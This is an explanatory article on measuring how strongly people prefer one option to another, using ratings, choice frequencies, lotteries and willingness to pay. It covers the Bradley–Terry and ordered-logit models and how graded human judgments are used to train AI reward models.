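# Measuring how strongly a person prefers one thing to another with ratings, response times and lotteries

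## What a single choice leaves out and what a scale of strength must fix

Strength of preference, or preference intensity, is how much more a person wants one outcome than another. Economists and psychologists represent it as the difference between two utilities, which are numbers assigned to outcomes so that the ones a person prefers get higher numbers. A single choice shows the direction of that difference but not its size. Someone who chooses tea over coffee may be nearly indifferent between them or may detest coffee.

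Knowing which option a person prefers is enough to pick the best item off a menu. The strength of the preference matters when a decision trades one gain against another, as in a gamble or a public budget. It also matters when training AI systems on human judgments, because improving the answer to one question can worsen the answer to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method given only better-or-worse judgments can always find the AI model its developer would prefer. Researchers try to measure strength of preference using graded ratings, the time a person takes to decide, and choices between lotteries, which are options that yield stated outcomes with stated probabilities.

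Suppose Ana prefers A to B and B to C. Utilities of 1, 2/3 and 0 for A, B and C fit her preferences, but so do 1, 0.1 and 0. Choices between sure things can't distinguish these two sets of numbers, because both predict that she takes A over B, B over C, and A over C. Suppose she is instead offered either B for certain or a coin toss that yields A on heads and C on tails. Under expected utility theory, people value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, which is 1/2 for this coin toss with either set of numbers. The theory therefore predicts that Ana will choose B if its utility is 2/3 and the coin toss if it is 0.1.

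The position of B between A and C differs. With B at 2/3, the step from B up to A is 1/3 and the step from C up to B is 2/3, so the strengths of the two preferences are in the ratio 1:2. With B at 0.1, the steps are 0.9 and 0.1, and the ratio is 9:1. Suppose that 1:2 is right for Ana. Ratings, response times and lotteries are then different ways of trying to recover that ratio from what she says and does.

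### Ordinal and cardinal scales

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries meaning. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, define an ordinal utility function as one that is unique up to any increasing transformation, so any rule that preserves the order produces numbers that serve as well as the old ones. Squaring is such a rule for numbers from zero up. It turns Ana's 1, 2/3, 0 into 1, 4/9, 0, and changes the ratio of her two preferences from 1:2 to 5:4. Her preference for A over B was the weaker of the two and is now the stronger, so an ordinal scale cannot determine which is stronger.

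Averages of ordinal utilities are also unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two even-chance prospects, one over outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, the other over outcomes with 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes but changes the averages to 3 and 5, which reverses the ranking of the two prospects.

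A cardinal scale, or interval scale, allows far fewer changes. The only permitted ones are positive affine transformations, which replace u by v = a·u + c, with a above zero. The number a resets the unit and c resets the zero. Neither affects Ana's ratio:

v(A) − v(B) = (a·u(A) + c) − (a·u(B) + c) = a·(u(A) − u(B)), and in the same way v(B) − v(C) = a·(u(B) − u(C)).

Divide the first difference by the second and a cancels, so (v(A) − v(B))/(v(B) − v(C)) = (u(A) − u(B))/(u(B) − u(C)) = 1/2.

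Conversely, if C is set at 0 and A at 1, and the gap between A and B is half the gap between B and C, then B must be at 2/3. So with three outcomes, the ratio of the two gaps is all that a cardinal scale adds to a ranking.

Everyday temperature scales behave like this, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses them for the comparison. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so "twice as hot" in one scale is not twice as hot in the other. The ratio of two temperature differences, however, is the same in both scales. Readings of 10, 30 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 86 and 104 in Fahrenheit, and the upper gap is half the lower one in both, 10 to 20 in Celsius and 18 to 36 in Fahrenheit. Asking whether Ana likes A twice as much as B is like asking whether 20 degrees is twice as hot as 10, but it is sensible to ask whether her preference for B over C is twice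 as strong as her preference for A over B, provided something fixes the scale.

Baccelli and Mongin point out that a utility scale can be cardinal relative to a format, a rule that connects numbers with behaviour. If Ana ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of utilities, her utilities are fixed within that format except for the choice of unit and zero. But her ranking doesn't require that format. If all utilities are zero or above, squaring every lottery's average leaves the ranking unchanged. Any method of measuring strength of preference needs some such rule, and the ratio it produces can be trusted only as far as the rule can.

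Economists spent much of the last century arguing over whether any evidence could show how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. In the 1900s, Vilfredo Pareto argued that a theory of consumer demand needs only a ranking of bundles of goods, and this became the standard view after John Hicks and Roy Allen made the same case in 1934. Pareto had considered whether a consumer could compare the move from one bundle to another with a move between two others, but dropped the idea as too imprecise for science. Moscati's *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* argues that cardinal utility came out of the discussion of such moves during the ordinalist period, not before it, as popular histories have it. Ragnar Frisch set out axioms for choices between such moves in 1926, and Franz Alt extended this work in the 1930s, as Dimand (2023) recounts in *Irving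 Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility*. This approach relies on judgments like "I prefer $10 to nothing more strongly than I prefer $110 to $100", an example from Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*. Most economists distrusted such judgments because they rest on introspection. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern offered a cardinal scale that economists found more acceptable because it was derived from preferences between lotteries (Frank Ramsey had derived one in 1926, with little notice). After some quarrelling, economists accepted that this scale was cardinal in the mathematical sense, but declined to read it as a measure of how good an outcome is for the person.

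### Getting size out of repeated choices

Another way to look for how strong a preference is would be to repeat ordinary choices. People often choose differently when they meet the same pair again, and they waver more when the two options are close. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) describe this pattern in judgments of brightness and loudness, favourite colours and gambles for money. If Ana picks B over C more reliably than she picks A over B, the gap between B and C may be larger.

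The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns this into arithmetic. It gives the probability that a person picks x over y as a logistic function of the utility difference:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/s))

Here s is the scale of the noise in the person's choices. Equal utilities give a probability of 1/2, and the probability climbs towards 1 as the gap widens. Solving for the gap gives u(x) − u(y) = s·ln(P/(1 − P)), which is s times the logarithm of the odds. Suppose Ana picks A over B in 73 percent of many repetitions and B over C in 88 percent. The log odds are very nearly 1 and 2, so the two utility gaps are in the ratio 1:2. The model can be checked against her choices between A and C. That gap should be 3s, so she should pick A over C about 95 percent of the time.

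All of this depends on the noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the Bradley–Terry formula. The paper is about reward models, which developers train on human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. It assumes that each output has a fixed utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator picks the output with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula; if they follow a normal distribution, the result is Louis Thurstone's older model. The noise in this derivation is disagreement between people, so when 73 of 100 annotators prefer one answer, the 73 percent describes the group, and each of those 73 may prefer it enormously or hardly at all. Measuring how strongly Ana prefers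 an answer this way requires repeated choices by Ana herself.

The logistic curve and the bell curve give similar results in the middle of the range but differ near certainty. Ana's 73 and 88 percent imply gaps in preference with a ratio of about 1:1.9 on the bell curve, close to the 1:2 on the logistic curve. If she decides a pair the same way 99.9 percent of the time, the gap between its options is about seven times that of the 73-percent pair on the logistic curve, but only five times on the bell curve.

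Unequal noise is a more serious problem. Choice probabilities depend only on the utility gap divided by the noise scale s, so if utilities and noise both double, nothing observable changes. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) therefore fixes the noise scale by convention rather than estimating it along with the utilities. This is harmless if s is the same for all of Ana's pairs, because it cancels from the ratio of gaps just as the unit does. But if the noise is twice as large when she compares A with B as when she compares B with C, the same 73 and 88 percent come from two equal gaps, and the true ratio is 1:1. The check on A and C cannot rule this out if that pair can have its own noise scale.

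Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a version of this problem in AI training, where some prompts (the requests a system answers) are vaguer than others and so produce noisier judgments. They give each prompt its own noise scale. In such a model, two gaps on the same prompt still have a definite ratio, but gaps on different prompts have one only if further evidence determines the scales.

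Whitfill and Slocum describe two comparisons. In the first, the texts are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one text gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better text in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same size, even though the medical one is far larger. The noise seems smaller in the spelling case, since two texts that otherwise match give people little to hesitate over. But defending the model this way means giving up its assumption of equal noise, and without that assumption the choice frequencies no longer measure size.

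According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, choices reveal nothing about a person's preference, not even its direction, without some assumption about noise. Their counterexample uses asymmetric noise. For example, suppose x is worth one unit less than y, and noise adds 2 to the difference (x's value minus y's) with probability 3/4 and subtracts 6 otherwise, so that it averages zero. The person then picks x in 75 percent of trials while preferring y. Assuming symmetric noise rules this out, so the more frequent choice reveals the direction of the preference. Comparing the strength of preferences across pairs requires a stronger assumption, which they call Fechnerian, that the noise has the same distribution in every pair. Because utility can't be observed directly, choices alone can't confirm either assumption. They cite a case in which the same data set favoured rivals of expected utility when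 the analysts assumed equal noise, but gave no reason to abandon expected utility when the analysts let the noise vary.

### One answer per pair, or the same answer every time

Even if all the model's assumptions hold, including equal logistic noise (with s set to 1), the model needs choice frequencies, and a single comparison doesn't provide one. If Ana picks A over B once, the probability of that choice was 50 percent if there was no gap, 73 percent with a gap of 1 in A's favor, and 99 percent with a gap of 5. It was still 27 percent if she prefers B by one unit.

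Unanimous answers are hardly more useful. If a person always picks x over y, the formula requires an infinite utility difference, as *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) notes. More realistically, a person might make the same choice twenty times in a row. That would be unsurprising for any gap from about 1.8 upwards, so it gives a rough lower bound on the gap but no upper bound. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) show that when the estimate uses choices alone, its error grows exponentially with the size of the utilities. This is because the information in each choice is proportional to P·(1 − P), which shrinks towards zero as P approaches 1. Repeated choice is therefore least informative about the size of strong preferences, where size matters most. Estimating a gap with a standard error of a quarter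 of a unit takes about 80 repetitions when the gap is 1, about 150 when it is 2, and about 2,400 when it is 5.

Data sets vary greatly in how many comparisons they contain for each item, as Sun and colleagues show with two examples from AI. Public chatbot rankings had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model, which is ample for the Bradley–Terry model. In the data that developers use for reward models, each response is typically compared only once, with one other response. The fitted model scores a response from features that it shares with other responses, so the size of any one gap comes mostly from other people's comparisons of other texts. Sun and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the best response to a given prompt, because any scoring that keeps the order right will find it. They are right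 about that purpose, but their argument doesn't help with Ana, because we already know her order and need to measure the strength of her preference.

Measuring Ana's preferences therefore takes richer evidence than choices alone, and it involves two separate tasks. The first is to fix her own scale. This requires answers or behaviour, and a defensible rule for turning them into utilities, that together distinguish 1:2 from 9:1 and every other ratio. The second is to relate her scale to another person's. The unit and zero of each person's scale are conventions, so two people can agree on every ranking and every lottery even if, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other.

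## Asking directly how much better one option is

The most direct way to learn how much more Ana wants one thing than another is to ask her. Depending on the question, she may only have to mark a scale, or she may have to compare two improvements or name a price.

### Forms of the question

In the simplest form, Ana rates each option separately. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on AI models tailored to individual users, participants rated their conversations with four models from 0 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect"). A hundred options need only a hundred ratings, while comparing every pair would take 4,950 questions. If Ana rates A, B and C at 90, 70 and 30, the gaps are 20 and 40, which suggests that her preference for B over C is twice as strong as her preference for A over B. This assumes that ten points stand for the same amount of utility everywhere on the scale, which the ratings don't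 confirm. Gerasimou (2019) argues in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* that rating forces a person to place every option on one numerical scale, which may be more demanding than judging options two at a time.

In a graded comparison, Ana sees two options together and says which is better and by how much, choosing from answers such as "slightly better", "better", "much better" and "very much better". She no longer has to remember how she used the scale for earlier items. But the labels only give an order, so estimating how much larger a difference "much better" means than "slightly better" takes a statistical model and many answers.

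A slider replaces the labels with a position between the two options. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, used one to teach a robot how people wanted it to serve a drink. People watched videos of two movements and set the slider between −1 (a strong preference for one) and 1 (a strong preference for the other), in steps of 0.1. In the underlying model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in utility until the slider reaches its end. If Ana's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 2/3 and 0, and the end of the slider stands for the gap between A and C, she should set it near 0.3 for A over B and near 0.7 for B over C.

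In two studies, with 18 and 14 people, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a question that had only three answers: one movement, the other, or about equal. After ten questions of each kind, the slider data better predicted how people would answer further questions, but people did not like the robot's resulting behaviour significantly more. They found the three-answer question slightly easier and did not find the slider more expressive.

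Ana can also compare two improvements, by saying whether the step from C up to B is larger than the step from B up to A. She doesn't have to give a number, but she may have to keep four options in mind at once. Baccelli and Mongin describe a 1955 version by the philosopher Patrick Suppes and his co-author Winet that uses choice instead of introspection. A housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, that trade is the larger improvement for her, provided the value of each appliance doesn't depend on what else she owns. Ten years later, Suppes and Duncan Luce still knew of no experiment that had tried this.

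The most demanding question is how much Ana would pay, at most, to get one option instead of another. She answers in money, a unit she uses every day, and can do so whether the options are phone plans or medical advice. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the method needs two substantial assumptions. Ana must rank sums of money the same way whichever option she has, and for any two options, some sum must exactly make up the difference.

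### When comparing steps gives a cardinal scale

Theorists have worked out in detail when comparisons of steps amount to a cardinal scale. Write xy ≽ zw when Ana judges the step from y to x to be at least as large as the step from w to z, xy ≻ zw when she judges it larger, and xy ~ zw when she judges the two equal. Utilities fit her judgments if

xy ≽ zw exactly when u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w).

For this to work, her judgments have to behave like differences between numbers. The main conditions are:

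- Transitivity: if xy ≽ zw and zw ≽ pq, then xy ≽ pq. She must also be able to compare any two steps.
- Reversal: if xy ≽ zw, then wz ≽ yx. If going from y to x is the larger gain, going back from x to y is the larger loss.
- Adding adjacent steps: if xy ≽ x′y′ and yz ≽ y′z′, then xz ≽ x′z′. Two larger steps in a row make a larger step overall.
- Enough intermediate outcomes: if xz ≻ pq ≻ yz, then there is some outcome w for which wz ~ pq. If x is too good to match a given step and y is not good enough, something in between matches it exactly.

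In the 1930s Oskar Lange tried to derive a cardinal scale from judgments like these, but his proof was unsound. Alt succeeded in 1936. Under conditions of this kind (plus a technical one, such as continuity), utilities that fit the judgments exist and form a cardinal scale. Shapley's *Cardinal utility from intensity comparisons* (1975) covers outcomes that form a continuous range, such as amounts of money. Köbberling's *Strength of preference and cardinal utility* (2006) gives simpler and more general conditions, from which all the earlier derivations follow.

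Intermediate outcomes are what turn an order into a ratio. With only A, B and C, Ana can report that the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A. This puts u(B) somewhere above 1/2, which rules out 0.1 but leaves 0.6, 2/3 and 0.95. Now suppose that there is a midpoint M, and that Ana judges the step from C to M equal to the step from M to B, and each of them equal to the step from B to A. Then

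u(M) − u(C) = u(B) − u(M) = u(A) − u(B) = d.

Adding the three steps gives u(A) − u(C) = 3d. With C at 0 and A at 1, d is 1/3, so u(M) = 1/3 and u(B) = 2/3. She therefore prefers B to C twice as strongly as she prefers A to B, and she never had to state a number.

This depends on finding M, which may not exist if A, B and C are three flats or medical treatments. Gerasimou notes that a finite set of options can satisfy the condition on intermediate outcomes only if neighbouring options are equally spaced, as C, M, B and A are here.

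Money is easier, because a researcher can vary it in small amounts. Abdellaoui and colleagues had 47 students build a series of increasing amounts, starting from 5,000 French francs (about $850). At each step, a student judged how high the next amount had to be for the improvement to be as strong as the first one, from 5,000 francs to the second amount in the series. After six steps, the amount averaged about 30,000 francs. The steps were not equal in francs, so utility was not linear in money over this range. The utilities agreed well with those the researchers derived from the same students' choices between lotteries.

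### Ordering steps without measuring them

Gerasimou doubts that people's judgments have as much structure as a cardinal scale requires. Such a scale implies that Ana prefers B to C exactly twice as strongly as she prefers A to B. Ana doesn't have to judge this ratio directly, since it follows from her judgments that certain steps are equal, but judging two steps exactly equal also requires precision.

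The condition on adding adjacent steps is especially controversial. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1938 that there was "absolutely no a priori reason" for people to satisfy it. To see how it can fail, suppose that Ana still ranks A above B, B above M and M above C, but now orders the steps between them as follows, in a pattern that Gerasimou uses as an example:

AC ≻ BC ≻ AM ≻ AB ≻ BM ≻ MC

Ana judges the step AB larger than BM, and BM larger than MC. AM is made up of AB and BM, while BC is made up of BM and MC, so AM should be larger than BC, but she judges it smaller. No utilities can fit these answers, because if u(A) − u(B) is greater than u(M) − u(C), adding u(B) − u(M) to both sides makes u(A) − u(M) greater than u(B) − u(C). Yet her answers are transitive, and they don't look absurd. Perhaps any long step up from C feels large to her.

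Gerasimou's model allows such answers but has no cardinal scale. It assigns a number s(x, y) to each step instead of a utility to each option. The numbers must follow the person's ordering of the steps, and reversing a step must reverse its sign. If Ana prefers x to y and y to z, s(x, z) also can't be below s(x, y) or s(y, z). Her six steps can have the numbers 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. These numbers are only ranks, so giving AB a 3 and MC a 1 doesn't mean that AB is three times as large. Utilities exist only if the steps can be renumbered in the same order so that s(x, z) = s(x, y) + s(y, z).

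Gerasimou (2020), in *Intensity-Efficient and Intensity-Positional Allocations*, counts how many orderings without ties fit each model. With three options, all 12 orderings that the ordinal model allows also fit utilities, so Ana's answers about A, B and C could reveal a failure of additivity only if she called some steps equal. With four options, 240 of 384 orderings fit utilities, and with five options only 13,680 of 92,160 do, or 15 percent. The 15 percent is a share of possible orderings, and nearly all people could fall within it if they judge steps by something like a utility scale. The counts show that additivity is a strong assumption and that an experimenter needs only four or five options to test it.

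An ordering of steps is enough to compare one gain with one loss, but it generally isn't enough to tell whether one large gain outweighs two smaller losses, because that requires adding the losses together.

### Willingness to pay for a better AI answer

AI developers face many such trade-offs at once. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples during a run of direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on people's choices between answers. The fit improved overall but got worse on 27 percent of the prompts.

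The theorem that better-or-worse judgments are not enough has a short proof. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. One gives the better medical answer and the other writes the better email. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other cares more about the email, so they want different models. A training method would receive the same judgments from both developers and pick the same model, which would be wrong for one of them. More judgments of this kind can't help, because the developers agree on all of them.

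The proof concerns comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Asking which of the two improvements matters more would distinguish these developers without mentioning money. With many prompts, though, the gains and losses have to be added up, and Whitfill and Slocum propose using payments to do this. They prove that if payments cover every prompt and every pair of answers, and utility is linear in money, training on the payments always finds the preferred model.

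Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgments. The pairs of answers came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from a set of conversations released by Anthropic. For each pair, the labeller stated the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the other. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing the better answer. One stated a high amount for a full answer to a question about data structures, where the alternative was the error message "#NAME?", and a low amount was given for a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family".

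Whitfill and Slocum checked that the payments contained more than noise by training one model on payments and another on choices, then using both to predict held-out payments. The model trained on payments had a 56 percent lower mean squared error, so the payments follow a pattern that the choice-trained model misses. But that pattern may not be strength of preference. If labellers tended to pay more for longer answers, a model could also reduce its error by learning that habit.

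Whitfill and Slocum also object to the Bradley–Terry model because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak, because the model assumes logistic noise in judgments of a given pair but doesn't restrict how the gap between the two options varies across pairs.

The best evidence for the payments comes from the smallest training experiment. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on payments favoured the labeller's preferred model 90 percent of the time, and training on choices did so 83 percent of the time. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on payments was right 92 percent of the time and training on choices 33 percent (both counted as right where a labeller was indifferent). The test is useful because it compares the payments with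 a separate judgment by the same person.

In another experiment, a reward model supplied the preferences instead of people. Training on exactly how much better one option was produced a 50 percent higher average score than training only on which option was better. It also did better after 2,000 steps than the other method did after more than 14,000. But these labels contained no human error, so the experiment shows how much accurate data on preference strength would help but doesn't test whether people can provide it.

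The last experiment trained a chatbot on the human data:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the labeller preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as an AI model judged it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
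| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As Whitfill and Slocum expected, results improved on the important cases and worsened on style. But most of the differences are small and reported without margins of error, and many of the figures are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The figures also depend heavily on a setting that limits how much training can change the model. With a looser limit, the figures in the top row were 50 percent for choices and 65 percent for payments. With a tighter limit, both were 34 percent.

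Adding up payments also assumes that $5 is worth five times as much to a person as $1, which is nearly true for small sums. Suppose that Ana has $1,000 and that her utility is the logarithm of the money she has left. Giving up $5 then lowers her utility 5.01 times as much as giving up $1. But giving up $500 lowers it about 6.6 times as much as giving up $100, so payments of $500 and $100 would understate the ratio between her preferences. Abdellaoui and colleagues rejected linear utility over thousands of francs, but noted that utility is close to linear for moderate amounts. The assumption is therefore reasonable for small improvements to a chatbot's answers. It is much less reasonable for avoiding dangerous medical advice, because Ana might offer most of what she has, and her wealth would cap her answer.

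The labellers also never paid anything. Economists often give people a reason to answer honestly by using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which a person states a maximum price and then buys only if a randomly drawn price is no higher. The buyer pays the drawn price, so overstating the maximum risks paying more than the item is worth to them, and understating it risks missing a good purchase. *PRISM-X* used this mechanism for weekly subscriptions to its AI models, but with hypothetical payments, which removes the penalty for a careless answer. Whitfill and Slocum defend hypothetical payments by citing research that found no major difference between real and hypothetical ones. Exaggerating every payment by the same factor would not affect the measurement of strength, since doubling all of Ana's payments leaves their ratios unchanged. The ratios would change if she exaggerated more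 for medical answers than for emails.

Two other features of the data are harder to defend. Whitfill and Slocum pooled payment figures with answers given as multiples of a reference improvement, which they set at 1. To put these answers on a common scale, they propose dividing each labeller's figures by that person's standard deviation, which assumes that everyone's preferences vary equally in strength. They also paid bonuses for agreement between labellers, which gave each labeller a reason to guess what others would say. Even so, agreement on a small shared set was only about 67 percent.

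### Signs that the answers do not measure strength

Answers at the end of a scale give only a lower bound on the gap. In Wilde and colleagues' model, a person pushes the slider all the way once a gap exceeds some fraction of the largest possible gap. Suppose that Ana does this for any gap at least half as large as the one between A and C. She then sets the slider at about 2/3 for A over B, and at 1 for both B over C and A over C. The gap between A and B appears to be two thirds of the gap between B and C, when it is really half. A researcher can spot the problem because Ana gives the same answer for B over C and A over C even though she prefers A to B. If the slider measured differences, her answers for A over B and B over C would add up to her answer for A over C. The subscription prices in *PRISM-X* ran from $0 to $10, so a participant willing to pay $12 for one model and $30 for another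 would have had to give the same answer for both.

If Ana's answers cluster in the middle of the scale, she may be nearly indifferent or may just dislike extreme answers. Including a pair in which one option is obviously much better helps to show which. If she puts that pair near the middle too, she is avoiding the ends of the scale.

Ratings can also depend on what else is on the list. Suppose a researcher adds D, which Ana likes less than C. She might make room for D by changing her ratings of A, B and C from 90, 70 and 30 to 95, 85 and 65. The gaps shrink from 20 and 40 to 10 and 20, but their ratio is still 1:2. If she instead spreads the four options evenly, at 100, 67, 33 and 0, the ratio becomes about 1:1, and her ratings now show little more than her ranking. The researcher can check for this by showing her A, B and C alongside different sets of other options and seeing whether the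 ratio changes.

Drift over a session has a similar effect. If Ana becomes ten points harsher after rating A, she gives 90, 60 and 20, and the ratio of the gaps becomes 3:4. Randomising the order of the options keeps drift from always favouring the same ones. Asking about A again at the end reveals the drift, because she now gives A 80.

Small inconsistencies in ratings matter more for the gaps between them than for the ratings themselves. If Ana's rating of B moves from 70 to 80, the ratio of the gaps goes from 1:2 to 1:5, and if it moves to 60, the ratio becomes 1:1. Her ratings on two different days could therefore be very similar but differ on which preference is stronger, so a retest should compare the gaps.

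Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise in such answers at 0.35, on a slider from −1 to 1. With that much noise, an answer that should be at 1/3 lands on the wrong side of zero about one time in six, and it takes about 12 independent answers to bring the standard error of their average down to 0.1. Some of this noise may come from their model rather than from the people, since the model can leave out things that people care about. Asking the same people the same questions again, after long enough for them to forget their answers, would help to separate the two, because an omission in the model would produce the same error each time, whereas people's random errors would vary.

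## Turning graded answers into utilities

People usually give graded comparisons in words, which researchers have to turn into numbers. The simplest way is to count "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3. If Ana calls A slightly better than B, and B better than C, this gives the correct ratio of 1:2 between the two gaps, but only by luck. Coding the words as 1, 4 and 9 keeps their order but makes the ratio 1:4. Asking her to compare A with C doesn't show which coding is right, because "much better" covers every gap above a certain size.

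Researchers can build the assumption that grades are equally spaced into the data before anyone fits a model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of graded comparisons between AI answers, built at Nvidia. Annotators chose a grade from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar grades and rounded the result. Averaging a 1 and a 3 to get 2 assumes that "better" lies halfway between "slightly better" and "much better". Averaging and rounding also gave 22 percent of pairs a 0, a grade no annotator could choose, from split judgments such as −1, −1 and 1.

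### Letting the answers place the thresholds

The ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered answers, doesn't assume that the grades are equally spaced. Suppose Ana compares x and y, and let d = u(x) − u(y). She perceives d + ε, where ε is noise with a logistic distribution. Thresholds divide the possible differences into bands, and she gives the answer for the band that d + ε falls in. With thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃ above zero and their mirror images below it, there are seven bands. She answers "about equal" between −t₁ and t₁, "x slightly better" between t₁ and t₂, "x better" between t₂ and t₃, and "x much better" above t₃. The three bands below −t₁ are the same grades for y.

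Set the noise scale at 1 and write σ(v) for 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The perceived difference passes a threshold t with probability σ(d − t). The probability of a band is the chance of passing its lower threshold minus the chance of passing its upper one, so

P(x better) = σ(d − t₂) − σ(d − t₃).

With a single threshold at zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. Now suppose that Ana's gap between B and C is 2:

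| Ana's answer | Thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | Thresholds at 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| C better, by any amount | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| About equal | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| B slightly better | 19.5% | 44.0% |
| B better | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| B much better | 37.8% | 7.6% |

Her most common answer is "much better" with the first set of thresholds and "slightly better" with the second, although her preference is the same. Estimating the size of the gap from the label alone would therefore give two different results.

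We can recover the gap d from the frequencies, because the log odds of passing a threshold t are d − t. In both columns, Ana says at least "B slightly better" 81.8 percent of the time, for log odds of 1.5, and at least "about equal" 92.4 percent of the time, for log odds of 2.5. These equal d − t₁ and d + t₁, so their average is d = 2 and half their difference is t₁ = 0.5. We can find the other thresholds the same way.

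Graded answers help most with strong preferences. Measuring a gap of 5 took about 2,400 plain choices, but if Ana's scale has a known threshold at 5, she passes it half the time, and about 64 answers give the same precision. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) makes the general point, with normal instead of logistic noise (the ordered probit), that a rating carries little information about an item whose value lies far from every threshold. If the scale's top grade started at 1, Ana would still give the same answer almost every time.

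### How reward models use the labels

Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to reduce a quantity called the loss. In plain Bradley–Terry training, the loss for a pair is −ln σ(d), where d is now the preferred answer's score minus the other's. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers with graded data most often use this loss and keep only which answer was preferred, not how strongly.

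*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chatbots, added a margin m to the loss, making it −ln σ(d − m). Meta set m by hand to 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", or to a third of those values. If the preferred answer scores 2 higher, the plain loss is only 0.13, but with a margin of 3 it is 1.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. The margins made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, but they also split its scores into two clumps, especially when they were large. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later dropped the margins because their benefit shrank as the data grew.

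Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by the strength instead, giving −m·ln σ(d) with m from 1 to 3. One "much better" therefore counts as three votes of "slightly better". If one annotator calls x much better and another calls y slightly better, x gets three votes and y gets one, so the loss is smallest at a gap of ln 3, about 1.1. If all the annotators prefer x, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whether they call x slightly or much better. In that case, the weights affect how strongly each pair influences training, but they don't set a target for the gap.

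Soft labels do set a target for the gap, by turning each grade into a probability that the preferred answer is really better, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 from the strongest grade to the weakest. The loss is smallest when σ(d) equals that probability, which puts the gaps at 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. A developer who chose 0.99 for the top grade would raise its gap to 4.6 without any new evidence about preferences. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) justifies soft labels by assuming that, on average, the grades match the true probability of preferring the answer, and reports that finer grades produce more accurate reward models. But the probability that an answer is better doesn't measure how much better it is, as Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example shows.

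Wang and colleagues compared plain, margin and weighted training on the same 6,766 pairs. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known better answers. The plain and margin versions both scored 91.5 percent, and the weighted version scored 92.7. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that margins alone also helped little on the tenth of its data with the strongest preferences, but worked well with soft labels.

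### Thresholds learned from data

The developer chooses the numbers in all these methods. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead use the ordered logit in *Beyond Binary Preferences* to learn the thresholds together with the scores. They trained three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data and on its successor, HelpSteer3. The version that worked best has thresholds symmetric around zero, as in Ana's example.

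With Llama and HelpSteer2, this version misranked 282 RewardBench pairs, while plain Bradley–Terry training misranked 433. This is strong evidence that graded labels contain information that a simple choice lacks, but RewardBench only tests whether the model ranks the better answer first.

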